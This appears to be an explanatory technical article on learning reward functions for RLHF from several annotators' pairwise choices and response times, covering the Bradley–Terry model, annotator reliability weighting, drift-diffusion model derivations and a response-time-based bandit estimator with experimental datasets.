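# Learning a reward function from several annotators' choices and response times

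## What choices from several annotators leave out

Reward learning from pairwise comparisons is a way to train a computer system towards goals that people can recognise but find hard to write down. A person called an annotator looks at many pairs of options and says which option in each pair is better. A program then fits a reward function to these answers, giving each option a number so that preferred options score higher. Developers train the system to produce options with high scores. They use the method for recommender systems, assistive robots and, most visibly, language models, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

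Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual procedure for training a language model on human feedback. Developers first fine-tune the model on good answers written by people. They then show annotators pairs of the model's answers and fit a reward function to the annotators' choices. Finally, they adjust the model so that its answers earn more reward, with a penalty for changing it too much. Developers ask for comparisons because most people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. One of the paper's examples comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models. When asked who the South African president is, one model answered Jacob Zuma, while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The annotator preferred the second answer.

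### The Bradley–Terry model

People are not perfectly consistent, so a model of their answers has to deal in probabilities. Call the two options x and y, and write Z = +1 if the annotator chooses x and Z = −1 if the annotator chooses y. (For a language model, x stands for a prompt together with one of the responses to it.) The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and is still the standard, makes the chance of choosing x a logistic function of the difference in reward:

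P(Z = +1) = σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)).

If the two rewards are equal, the formula gives each option a 50% probability of being chosen. The option with the higher reward has a 73% probability if the difference is 1 and 88% if it is 2. The probabilities depend only on the difference, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change them, and the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

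Most theory in this field assumes a linear reward, r(x) = θ·φ(x), where φ(x) is a list of numbers describing the option x (its features) and θ is a list of weights of the same length. In a language model, the features can be the network's internal representation of the text, which has 4,096 numbers in LLaMA 7B. If ψ = φ(x) − φ(y) is the difference in features between options x and y, the choice model becomes P(Z = +1) = σ(θ·ψ).

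Suppose responses have two features, accuracy and brevity, with weights θ = (2, 0.5). Response x scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.2 for brevity, and response y scores 0.4 and 0.8. The feature difference is then ψ = (0.5, −0.6), the difference in reward is 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7, and the annotator chooses x about 67% of the time. In learning, θ is unknown, and the program estimates it from the feature differences ψ and choices Z in many comparisons. It looks for the θ that makes the observed choices most probable, which means maximising the sum of log σ(Z θ·ψ) over the dataset. Liu and colleagues point out that this is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences.

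Real preferences don't always fit the model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a cycle, in which a person prefers the first option to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, because a different attribute decides each comparison. No reward function can reproduce that. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved that the fit in such cases returns the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. Closeness here means Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. So when the model is wrong, the fitted reward depends partly on which pairs the developer showed people.

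### Combining annotators without response times

The discussion so far covers one annotator, or many who behave identically. Real datasets combine annotations from many people, and developers have three main ways of handling this.

The default is to ignore who gave each answer and fit a single θ to all of them. This assumes that all annotators share one reward function and answer with the same amount of randomness. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) observes that most RLHF methods work like this and in effect treat disagreement as noise. How much noise a pooled fit can tolerate depends partly on how the reward function is trained. In *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, Xue, An and colleagues (2023) simulated 100 annotators with differing consistency and error rates of up to 20%, and pooled their answers on simulated robot tasks.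 They held the reward function's internal representation close to a fixed distribution so that it wouldn't change sharply with each contradictory batch, and recovered much of the performance lost to noise. But apart from some differences in short-sightedness, their annotators all judged by the same true reward. Their disagreement really was noise, so we can learn little from the experiment about people who want different things.

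A more careful approach estimates how reliable each annotator is. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, give annotator s a number β_s between −1 and 1 and write

P(Z = +1 | s) = σ(β_s (r(x) − r(y))).

An annotator with β = 1 follows the Bradley–Terry model, one with β = 0 chooses at random, and one with β = −1 tends to choose the worse option. Both the rewards and the reliabilities are unknown at first, so the program alternates between estimating them. It holds the rewards fixed and estimates each β_s from how well that person's answers agree with the rewards. It then holds the β_s fixed and re-estimates the rewards, giving little weight to answers from people with β near zero. The developer therefore does not need to add test questions with known answers.

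Reliability weighting assumes that one reward function is right for everybody and that annotators differ only in how faithfully they follow it. This makes a sincere annotator with opposite preferences indistinguishable from a saboteur. Both get a β near −1, and the program counts their answers in reverse.

The form of the reliability term also matters. In Crowd-BT, an older model that Chen and colleagues published in 2013, an annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model with some probability and otherwise follows it with the sign of every reward reversed. If that probability is 0.9, the annotator chooses the better option 89% of the time at a reward difference of 4, close to the 88% for an annotator with β = 0.5 in the formula above. At a difference of 8, the Crowd-BT annotator has levelled off at 90%, while the other reaches 98%. Crowd-BT therefore suits annotators who occasionally misread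 the question, while the β model suits those who struggle only when the options are close in reward.

Neither model handles consistent bias. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) considers evaluators who implicitly favour items from a particular group. Collecting more answers from them does not average out this error. Liu and colleagues add that a single reliability number per annotator is also crude, since the same person may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and poor on others.

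The remaining option is to fit more than one reward function. An annotator type is a group of annotators who share a reward function; Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) use the same definition in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*. The idea predates language-model training. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) treated answers as coming from a mixture of Bradley–Terry models, one for each type of user. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) fit several reward functions at once and assign each annotator to the one that makes that person's answers most probable. Fitting by type assumes that annotators fall into a limited number of groups and that enough answers can be traced to each person to identify their group.

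Using fewer groups makes people with different preferences share a reward function, which biases it for all of them, while using more groups leaves fewer answers for estimating each function and makes it erratic. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) defends clustering as a compromise between one reward model per person, which is impractical, and one for everybody, which fits badly. Sun and colleagues object that the developer has to fix the set of groups in advance. When a new person's preferences match none of the groups, the reward models perform poorly until the developer collects new data and retrains them.

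A more basic problem arises when nobody knows which answers came from the same person. Suppose that answers to one question split evenly between x and y. Every annotator might be indifferent, or half might have a difference in reward of +3 and the other half −3, so that 95% of one group and 5% of the other choose x. Both populations produce the same 50% split, so single anonymous answers to that question are not enough to distinguish them. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a general result of this kind by Qin and colleagues: when annotators differ, pairwise answers do not identify the distribution of their preferences, and identifying it requires rankings of three or more responses.

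### What a binary answer omits

All these methods start from comparisons, each of which yields at most one bit of information. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, give this limit as the reason why reward learning can take thousands of questions. The bit records which option won, but not preference strength, the size of the difference in reward. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone who picks apples over oranges and bananas over grapes. Nobody can tell from these two choices which preference is stronger.

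The strength of a preference matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a system must choose between a safe action with a mediocre result and a risky one that has a good result nine times in ten and a disastrous one otherwise. If the disaster is 5 units of reward worse than the mediocre result and the good result is 1 unit better, the gamble is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = +0.4 relative to playing safe, and the system should take it. If the good result is only 0.3 units better, the gamble is worth −0.23 and the system should decline. The order of the three results is the same in both cases, so a system that has learned only the order cannot choose correctly in both.

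Preference strength also helps a reward function generalise. Kaufmann and colleagues note that if a person strongly prefers a first option to a third, and only weakly prefers the first to the second, then the second must be better than the third. The choices alone would not show how the second and third compare, so someone would have to ask.

Choices contain some information about the strength of a preference. In the Bradley–Terry model, a stronger preference produces more consistent answers, so a developer who asks the same question many times can estimate the strength from how often each option is chosen. If the reward is linear, other comparisons that involve the same features also help with the estimate. But once the answers are almost always the same, a stronger preference can make them only slightly more consistent. The table applies the Bradley–Terry formula to preferences of increasing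 strength.

| Difference in reward, r(x) − r(y) | Chance that one answer is x | Chance that 20 independent answers are all x |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | below 0.01% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 88% | 8% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 70% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 95% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99% |

In every row, from a slight preference to an overwhelming one, a single answer is most likely to be x. Twenty answers separate the top rows from the bottom ones quite well, but they do little to separate the bottom rows from each other. For example, twenty answers of x out of twenty are unsurprising at a preference strength of 4 and nearly certain at 8.

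Statisticians express this through Fisher information, which measures how precisely a parameter can be estimated from data. Liu and colleagues show that, for a given ψ, a comparison contributes information in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of choosing x. A comparison with a difference of 4 therefore carries about a fourteenth of the information of an even split, and one with a difference of 8 about a 750th. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the example of an online shop that shows a customer one product after another, to buy or skip. The customer skips nearly all of them, so the choices reveal little about which products the customer mildly disliked and which they strongly disliked.

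When annotators differ in reliability, their choices leave a further ambiguity, because the choice probability depends only on the product of β_s and the difference in reward. An annotator with β = 1 and a difference of 2 chooses x 88% of the time, and so does one with β = 0.5 and a difference of 4. Doubling every reward and halving every β has no observable effect, so Shejole and colleagues have to fix the scale by convention. Choices are still enough to rank annotators by reliability if we assume they share a common reward, but not to tell whether a consistent annotator has strong preferences or answers carefully.

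### Three situations in which response times might help

Response time is how long an annotator takes to answer after a comparison is displayed. Software can record it with almost no extra work, and people tend to answer faster when their preference is stronger. How a developer can use response times depends on who the annotators are.

In the simplest case, all the annotators share one reward function, with the same θ, so it is right to pool their answers. The only problem is that each choice reveals little about the strength of the preference. Response times can supplement the choices, especially for the lopsided comparisons at the bottom of the table.

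Learning a reward function is harder when the annotators disagree and are anonymous. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) studies an extreme case in which each annotator i has personal weights θ_i and answers only one comparison. These annotators cannot be sorted into types, because that would take more than one answer from each. Even if every θ_i were known, someone would still have to choose how to combine them. Liu and colleagues list several defensible targets, including an average, a separate reward for each subgroup and a personal reward for each user. Echenique and colleagues choose the population-average reward, which is the mean of the individual reward functions and, for linear rewards, has weights equal to the average of the θ_i. A single Bradley–Terry model fitted to the choices does not in general converge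 to this reward, even with unlimited data.

Annotators may also differ in speed, whether or not they agree. Four seconds can be quick for a slow reader but slow for a fast one, so a developer who compares raw times across people may mistake a fast reader for someone with strong opinions. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore compare times only within a stratum, a group of comparisons whose times are reasonably comparable, such as those of one annotator. Grouping by annotator requires knowing which answers came from the same person, and an anonymous dataset lacks that information.

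## How one model produces both the choice and the time

Response times are useful only if people answer faster when their preference is stronger, which experiments on quick decisions support well. Converting a response time into a difference in reward also requires a formula. Most work in this field gets one from the drift-diffusion model (DDM), in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches one of two boundaries. The boundary it reaches determines the answer, and how long it takes to get there determines the response time.

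### The link between speed and preference strength

In tasks with a correct answer, such as saying which of two numbers is larger, people are known to take longer when the options are close together. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, trace similar findings about preferences back to a 1937 experiment on favourite colours, and cite later work on gambles and on choices between money now and money later. People also answer easy questions more consistently. The Bradley–Terry model accounts for this consistency but does not model response times.

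People deliberate longest over the decisions that matter least to them, which looks like a poor use of time. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues explain that people have to work out how much they value each option, and that discovering they are indifferent takes longer than recognising a clear preference.

*Revealed strength of preference* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2019) examined three kinds of decision. A hundred people chose between a sure amount and a 50/50 gamble, 41 chose between $25 today and a larger sum later, and 30 divided money between themselves and an anonymous stranger. The study summarised each person's taste in a single number, estimated from their choices. For delayed payments the number is a discount rate k, which makes a sum x received after D days worth x/(1 + kD) today. Each question has a value of k at which a person would be indifferent. For $25 today against $40 in 30 days it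 is 0.02, because 40/(1 + 0.02 × 30) = 25. Someone with a much lower k strongly prefers to wait, and someone with a much higher k strongly prefers the $25. In every dataset, people answered faster the further their own number was from the indifference value. The t-statistics were between 4.4 and 9.9 in size, well beyond what chance would produce.

The same data can be used to test whether response times distinguish people who all gave the same answer, which is harder. Konovalov and Krajbich took a few questions on which most people agreed, kept only the people who gave the popular answer, and ranked them by their median response time. They compared this with a ranking based on each person's choices across the whole experiment. The rank correlation was 0.50 for gambles, 0.59 for delayed payments, and 0.50 and 0.84 for two kinds of question about sharing. Each group had only 19 to 26 people,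 so the exact values are uncertain. They also tested response times from a single question. In one version of the gambling experiment, all 61 participants first considered an even chance of winning $12 or losing $7.50, and 44 declined. Among those 44, response time had a real but fairly weak rank correlation of 0.43 with the attitude to losses implied by their full set of choices.

Slow answers are also less stable. In the other version of the gambling experiment, people answered every question twice. Decisions they later reversed had taken 2.36 seconds, compared with 1.4 seconds for decisions they repeated.

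It is less clear how far this applies to the comparisons used to train language models. The decisions took one to three seconds on average, and Konovalov and Krajbich warn that the results may not extend to slower and more complex ones, such as judging two long answers from a chatbot. They also point out that a long response time can reflect careful thought instead of near-indifference. If annotators slow down to think, a method that treats slow answers as weak preferences will discount the opinions they considered most carefully.

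### What times add without a precise formula

Response times can help show which option someone prefers on average when choices alone would be misleading, even if we assume only that stronger preferences produce faster answers. Suppose someone's preference between x and y fluctuates. In 60% of moments x seems better by 1 unit, and in the other 40% y seems better by 4 units. They usually choose x, although y is better by 1 unit on average (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 4 = −1). Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that choice frequencies can't rule out cases like this unless we assume something about the shape of the fluctuations. Response times can, because the choices of y would be noticeably fast if they came from such strong preferences.

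Their test works as follows. Let p be the share of answers that favour x, with p above one half, and let F_x(t) and F_y(t) be the fractions of x-answers and y-answers that have arrived by time t. If

F_y(t) ≤ (p / (1 − p)) · F_x(t) for every t,

then x is at least as good as y on average, whatever the shape of the fluctuations. In the example p/(1 − p) is 1.5, and all the y-answers arrive before any of the x-answers, so the condition fails and we can't conclude that x is better. The condition gets easier to satisfy as the majority grows. With p = 0.9, the fraction of y-answers that have arrived can be up to nine times the fraction of x-answers.

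If the fluctuations are symmetric around their average, response times also show which of two preferences is stronger. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that the right measure is the time by which a fraction (1 − p)/p of the majority answers have arrived, not the mean or median time. When p = 0.8, that fraction is the first quarter. Under symmetry, a preference reverses exactly as often as it exceeds twice its average strength, and the majority answers are fastest when it exceeds that level. The measured time therefore corresponds to a preference of exactly twice the average, so a later time means a weaker average preference.

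These tests require many answers to the same question. They show which of two options is preferred or which of two preferences is stronger, but not the size of the difference, which is also needed to learn a reward function.

### Building the drift-diffusion model

Imagine an annotator who weighs x against y by gathering impressions, some favouring x and some favouring y. The DDM keeps a running total W of this evidence. The total starts at zero, and after deliberating for a time τ it is

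W_τ = vτ + B_τ.

The drift v is the average rate at which evidence accumulates in favour of x. In the model, it equals the annotator's difference in reward, r(x) − r(y), which is θ·ψ when the reward is linear. B_τ is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk whose change over any interval of length Δ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance Δ, and is independent of its earlier movement. The noise can be fixed at this level without loss of generality, because multiplying the noise, the drift and the boundary by the same number changes neither the choice nor the response time.

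The annotator stops at time T, when the total first reaches +b or −b. They choose x (Z = +1) if it reaches +b and y (Z = −1) if it reaches −b. A larger drift in either direction makes the answers faster and more consistent. A higher boundary b makes them slower and more consistent, so researchers interpret b as caution. Echenique and colleagues describe the process as a person learning about the relative quality of two options from noisy signals, who must decide when to stop because waiting has a downside.

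T covers only the time spent weighing the options, while a recorded response time also includes non-decision time, such as reading and clicking.

### Deriving the choice and the time together

If an annotator is indifferent, v = 0 and the total is pure noise. Every path has an equally likely mirror image that ends at the opposite boundary at the same moment. Each answer therefore has a 50% chance, however long the annotator takes. If f0(t) is the density of the stopping time in this case, the joint density of the answer and the time is ½·f0(t).

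Now add the drift, and cut the path into many short steps of length Δ. With drift, a step of size w has a normal density with mean vΔ and variance Δ. Dividing this by the density without drift gives exp(vw − v²Δ/2). To get the ratio for the whole path, we multiply the ratios for its steps. The step sizes add up to the final position and the step lengths add up to t, so the ratio is exp(v·W_t − v²t/2), and the route in between drops out. At the moment of stopping, the position is bz, where z is the answer. The joint density is therefore

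f(z, t) = ½ · f0(t) · exp(bvz − v²t/2).

Echenique and colleagues make the same step with Girsanov's theorem, the general result on changing the drift of Brownian motion.

The formula is the product of exp(bvz), which depends only on the answer, and f0(t)·exp(−v²t/2), which depends only on the time. So once v and b are fixed, the answer and the time are independent. An annotator takes as long, on average, to choose the worse option as to choose the better one. Independence also makes F_x and F_y identical, and p/(1 − p) is at least 1, so answers from a DDM always pass the test in *Time Will Tell*.

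The model can explain most of the finding that people more often reverse their slow decisions, even though it makes choice and response time independent for a given v. Across questions v varies, and a small v makes answers both slow and inconsistent. But Konovalov and Krajbich found that slow decisions were still more likely to be reversed after they adjusted for the estimated difference in value between the options. They suggest that the drift varies from one viewing of a question to the next, or that people start out leaning towards one kind of option. The basic DDM allows for neither, so its independence result is at best an approximation for these participants.

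The chance of each answer follows from the factor exp(bvz), which is e^(bv) for x and e^(−bv) for y. Dividing the first value by the sum of the two gives

P(Z = +1) = e^(bv) / (e^(bv) + e^(−bv)) = σ(2bv).

This is the Bradley–Terry model with the difference in reward multiplied by 2b. At b = 1/2, the formula becomes σ(r(x) − r(y)). A developer who adopts the DDM can therefore keep the usual model of choices and add a prediction about time. The mean of Z is the probability of choosing x minus the probability of choosing y, and it equals E[Z] = tanh(bv). Since tanh rises from −1 to 1 and is close to its argument near zero, E[Z] is approximately bv when bv is small.

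For the mean time, add the joint density over the two answers. This gives the density of the time alone, f0(t)·cosh(bv)·exp(−v²t/2), where cosh(u) = (e^u + e^(−u))/2. A density must integrate to 1, so

∫ f0(t) · exp(−v²t/2) dt = 1 / cosh(bv).

Differentiating both sides with respect to v brings down a factor of −vt inside the integral on the left, and gives −b·tanh(bv)/cosh(bv) on the right. Multiplying through by cosh(bv) turns the left side into −v·E[T], so

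E[T] = (b/v) · tanh(bv).

As v approaches zero, tanh(bv) approaches bv and the mean time approaches its maximum, b². Doubling an annotator's boundary therefore quadruples the mean time they spend on a question when they are indifferent between the options.

### The ratio of mean choice to mean time

Dividing the two means cancels the tanh and leaves a very simple identity:

E[Z] / E[T] = v / b.

We can also derive this without the density. Evidence accumulates at an average rate v, so the average total at the moment of stopping is v·E[T]. The total always stops at +b or −b, so its average is also b·E[Z]. Setting the two equal gives E[Z]/E[T] = v/b. With a fixed boundary, this ratio is exactly proportional to the difference in reward, however strong the preference. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* uses this relationship to estimate rewards by linear regression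 instead of logistic regression.

The table gives values for an annotator with b = 1/2, calculated from the formulas above. Time is in the model's own units. Differentiating the integral once more gives the variance of the time.

| Drift v | Chance of the preferred answer | Mean time E[T] | Standard deviation of T | E[Z]/E[T] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.231 | 0.186 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.151 | 0.108 | 6 |
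| 6 | 0.998 | 0.083 | 0.047 | 12 |

As v rises from 3 to 6, the probability of choosing the preferred answer increases by less than five percentage points, while the mean time falls by 45%. Above v = 6, the choice probability hardly changes, but the mean time is close to b/v, so it roughly halves each time the preference doubles in strength.

A single response time is still an unreliable measure of how strongly someone prefers one option. Its standard deviation is 57% of the mean at v = 6 and about 80% at v = 1, so someone with a weak preference can easily answer quickly.

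Fisher information allows a fairer comparison between the answer alone and the answer with its time. Suppose we know b and want to learn v. The logarithm of the joint density contains v only in bvz − v²t/2, and its second derivative with respect to v is −t. The information in the answer and time together is therefore E[T], the mean time. The information in the answer alone is b²(1 − tanh²(bv)). When the annotator is indifferent, both equal b², so recording the time adds nothing. At v = 1, the information is 0.231 with the time and 0.197 without it, which is still close. At v = 6, the values are 0.083 and 0.0025, so the answer and time together are more than thirty times as informative as the answer alone. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* plots the same two quantities and also concludes that times help most where preferences are strong.

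These gains assume that people behave as the model predicts, and some evidence suggests they do so closely enough for response times to help. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, 2025) used data from an earlier experiment in which people chose between money now and money later. It fitted the DDM to 100 of each participant's choices and their response times, then predicted 40 further choices. The predictions were wrong 6% of the time on average, and they were more accurate than those of a model fitted to the choices alone.

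### Telling caution from preference strength

The choice probability σ(2bv) depends only on the product of b and v, so choices alone cannot determine the two separately. The same ambiguity arises with the reliability weights β_s, with 2b in place of β_s. For example, an annotator with b = 1/2 and v = 2 has the same choice probabilities as one with b = 1/4 and v = 4, because bv = 1 for both.

Their speeds are very different. The mean time is 0.190 for the annotator with b = 1/2 and 0.048 for the one with b = 1/4, a factor of four. To recover both parameters, call the product m and the ratio q:

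m = bv = artanh(E[Z]) and q = v/b = E[Z]/E[T],

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. Then v = √(mq), with the same sign as E[Z], and b = √(m/q). For the more cautious annotator, E[Z] = 0.762 and E[T] = 0.190, so m = 1 and q = 4, which gives v = 2 and b = 1/2. For the other annotator q is 16, which gives v = 4 and b = 1/4.

The product of b and the drift is hard to estimate from a lopsided comparison, because artanh climbs steeply as E[Z] approaches 1 and one or two stray answers can change the estimate a lot. But if an annotator is equally cautious on every question, b is the same throughout, and we can estimate it from questions with evenly split answers, where the mean time is about b². If that time is 0.25, then b is 1/2. On a lopsided question with a mean time of 0.083, the drift must then be about 0.5/0.083 = 6. This calculation works even if every answer to the lopsided question was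 the same.

If the developer wants to rank options for one annotator, confusing b with v does no harm, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged. The confusion does matter when the developer combines annotators. Suppose two people both have a difference in reward of 2, but one has b = 1/2 and chooses the better option 88% of the time, while the other has b = 1 and chooses it 98% of the time. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices would give differences of 2 and 4, and averaging the two would give the more cautious person twice the influence.

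Even when everyone has the same boundary, a developer who doesn't know its value can't recover the scale of the rewards from choices alone. In their 2026 paper on anonymous annotators, Echenique and colleagues point out that even unlimited choice data can't identify the population-average weights in this case. They prove that response times make both the weights and the shared boundary recoverable.

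## Averaging repeated answers from annotators who share a reward function

The means in the identity E[Z]/E[T] = v/b are not directly observable. The simplest way to estimate them is to ask the same question many times. If K annotators have the same weights θ and boundary b, their answers to one comparison are K independent runs of the same drift-diffusion process, so their average choice and average response time approach E[Z] and E[T] as K grows.

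### From answers to weights

Write Z̄ for the average of the K choices and T̄ for the average of the K response times, after subtracting non-decision time. The developer divides one by the other to get R = Z̄/T̄, an estimate of v/b, and repeats this for every comparison in the dataset. Since v = θ·ψ, the ratios should lie on a straight line in the features, up to noise. An ordinary linear regression then looks for the weights w that minimise the sum of K(R − w·ψ)² over the comparisons. The solution is

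w = (Σ K ψψᵀ)⁻¹ Σ K ψ R,

and it estimates θ/b. Sun and colleagues use this averaging with b = 1/2 for everyone, so their ratios tend to 2v.

Suppose five annotators with b = 1/2 answer one comparison. Four choose x, after 0.06, 0.22, 0.35 and 0.28 units of time, and the fifth chooses y after 0.19. Then Z̄ = 0.6, T̄ = 0.22 and R is about 2.7, so the estimated difference in reward is about 1.4.

In the earlier example, θ = (2, 0.5) for accuracy and brevity. With so many annotators that the noise disappears, the comparison with ψ = (0.5, −0.6) gives R = 1.4, and another with ψ = (0.2, 0.4) gives R = 1.2. The only regression weights that fit both are w = (4, 1), and multiplying them by b = 1/2 gives θ. A developer who doesn't know b still learns that accuracy counts four times as much as brevity.

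If all K annotators choose x, the reward difference estimated from choices alone is infinite, because any finite difference leaves some chance of choosing y. The ratio is still finite and equals 1/T̄.

### Why the averages come first

The average of the annotators' individual Z/T ratios converges to the wrong number as more annotators are added. In the example with five annotators, this average is about 4.5 instead of 2.7, mostly because the answer that took 0.06 units contributes a ratio of nearly 17.

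The choice Z and the time T are independent for a given v and b, so the mean of Z/T is E[Z]·E[1/T]. The correct target is E[Z]/E[T]. These differ because E[1/T] is larger than 1/E[T] when times vary. An answer that is faster than the mean time raises the average of 1/T by more than an answer slower by the same amount lowers it.

We can calculate the size of the error exactly. For any positive time T, 1/T equals the integral of e^(−sT) over s from 0 to infinity, so we need the mean of e^(−sT), known as the Laplace transform of T. The derivation of the mean time already contains it. There, the integral of f0(t)·exp(−v²t/2) came to 1/cosh(bv). Replacing v² with v² + 2s, and restoring the factor cosh(bv) from the density of T, gives

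E[e^(−sT)] = cosh(bv) / cosh(b√(v² + 2s)).

Integrating this over s gives E[1/T], and multiplying by E[Z] = tanh(bv) gives the mean of Z/T. The table shows the result for b = 1/2.

| Drift v | Limit of the ratio of averages, v/b | Limit of the average of Z/T | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3.57 | 79% |
| 3 | 6 | 9.39 | 56% |
| 6 | 12 | 15.95 | 33% |

The excess is a larger percentage for weak preferences than for strong ones, so a preference six times as strong as another looks only about 4.5 times as strong. If the percentage were the same in every row, the excess would only change the scale of the rewards, which is arbitrary. Because it varies, the averages are no longer linear in ψ, and the weights from a linear regression would depend on which comparisons the dataset included.

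For a single comparison with a known boundary b, the maximum-likelihood estimate of v under the DDM is also b times the ratio of the average choice to the average response time. By the joint density of choice and time, the log-probability of K answers depends on v only through bv·ΣZ − v²·ΣT/2, which is largest at v = b·ΣZ/ΣT.

### How many annotators it takes

Suppose the average choice misses its mean by δ_Z and the average time misses its mean by δ_T. When both errors are small,

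R − v/b ≈ δ_Z/E[T] − E[Z]·δ_T/E[T]².

Averaging K independent answers divides the variance of each error by K, so the mean squared error of R shrinks in proportion to 1/K. Sun and colleagues use this expansion to prove the rate. Their lemma covers ratios of averages in general and does not exclude denominators close to zero, where the expansion fails. This problem does not arise in the DDM, because the density of T vanishes extremely fast as t approaches zero.

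The constant comes from a proof in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*. Independence removes the cross term, and the two remaining terms add up to 1/(b²·E[T]·K). Dividing by the square of the target v/b gives a relative squared error of 1/(K·bv·tanh(bv)). With b = 1/2, a typical error of 10% on one comparison requires about 430 annotators for a weak preference (v = 1), 74 at v = 3 and still 34 at v = 6.

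The regression doesn't need every ratio to be accurate, because random errors in different comparisons partly cancel. But each ratio also has a small bias at any finite K, and this bias does not cancel. With ten annotators, R is too large on average by about 7% at v = 1 and 3% at v = 6. The bias shrinks roughly as 1/K. Adding more comparisons with ten annotators each reduces the variance of the estimated weights, but they still converge to slightly wrong values.

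### The bandit problem behind the estimator

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2024, introduced this estimator to preference learning. In a bandit problem, a program learns by repeatedly deciding what to try next. Here it shows one person a pair of options, records their choice and response time, and then picks another pair. When a fixed total time runs out, it must recommend the option with the highest reward. The problem is linear because the reward is θ·φ(x).

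The repeated answers in this work came from one person facing the same comparison many times. Sun and colleagues replaced the repetitions with K annotators. The mathematics is the same as long as the annotators share θ and b. Their answers are arguably closer to independent than one person's, since someone who sees a question for the tenth time may just remember their earlier answers.

In each phase, the program presents a batch of questions, estimates the weights, and discards the options with the lowest estimated rewards. The next phase uses only the remaining options. The researchers compared two ways of estimating the weights. The choice-only estimator is logistic regression, which recovers 2bθ. The choice-plus-time estimator is the regression on ratios of averages, which recovers θ/b. Since the program only has to rank the options, either multiple of θ is enough.

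### Which comparisons gain most

For large samples, *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* derives how much each comparison contributes to the two estimators. With choices alone, the contribution is the Fisher information of the answer, b²(1 − tanh²(bv)). The guarantee for the choice-plus-time estimator instead gives every comparison the same contribution, the shortest mean response time of any comparison in the dataset.

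The minimum appears because the regression weights all ratios equally for a given K, even though ratios from fast comparisons have the largest variance. In a dataset with b = 1/2 that contains one balanced comparison and one with v = 6, the guarantee assigns 0.083 to each. For the choice-only estimator, the values are 0.25 for the balanced comparison and 0.0025 for the other. So the theory establishes a clear advantage for response times only when preferences are strong. It doesn't establish a loss when they are weak, because the true variance may be below the guarantee's upper bound.

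A developer who has only choice data could ask mostly about close calls. The researchers say this works less well than it sounds because people take longer over close calls, which uses up the budget, and because the program can't identify which comparisons are close until it has learned θ.

Fisher information makes the first reason precise. With times recorded, a comparison's information about v equals its mean time, so a second of deliberation yields the same amount of information however strong the preference is. With choices alone and b = 1/2, a second of deliberation on a comparison with v = 6 yields about 3% as much information as a second on a balanced one. Recording times therefore removes most of the reason to seek out nearly balanced comparisons. They keep some advantage because the person also spends time reading and clicking, which takes up a larger share of the total time when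 answers are quick.

The researchers first tested the estimators on artificial problems, each with ten options represented by random points on a sphere in five dimensions. They chose θ so that two options were nearly tied for best. They varied the boundary from 0.1 to 2.5 and multiplied the features by factors from 0.1 to 900 to make preferences weaker or stronger. For each combination, they generated 100 problems and simulated each 100 times, with 50 questions per simulation.

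As preferences grew stronger, the choice-only estimator found the best option more often at first, because the options were further apart, but then got worse as nearly all the answers became predictable. Asking more questions that were close calls helped at moderate strengths, though this version unrealistically used the true θ to select them. The choice-plus-time estimator beat both, with the largest margin where preferences were strong, and using times did no harm where preferences were weak.

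### The food-risk data and two snack experiments

The next tests used parameters taken from real people. The largest of the three datasets comes from an experiment on food and risk that Smith and Krajbich published in 2018. Its 42 participants each answered between 60 and 200 comparisons. Each option consisted of two food items, and choosing it gave the participant an equal chance of receiving either one. Before the comparisons, participants rated every item from −10 to 10. The experimenters also tracked their eye movements.

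*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* represents each option with five features: the participant's ratings of its two items, the squares of those ratings, and the product of the two ratings. The squares and the product let the reward depend on how good and bad items combine, which matters for a gamble. Because the features come from each participant's own ratings, two participants with the same θ respond in the same way to their own ratings but may still disagree about which food is better.

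The researchers fitted a separate θ, boundary and non-decision time to each participant. They did the same for two snack experiments. In one, participants compared each of 17 snacks with a fixed reference snack ten times, answering yes or no. In the other, they chose between pairs of snacks.

| Dataset | Participants | Comparisons each | Mean fitted boundary | Mean non-decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
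| Food-risk | 42 | 60–200 | 1.44 | 0.75 s |
| Snacks, yes or no | 31 | 167–170 after cleaning | 1.10 | 0.37 s |
| Snacks, pairs | 39 | 49–100 | 1.34 | 0.64 s |

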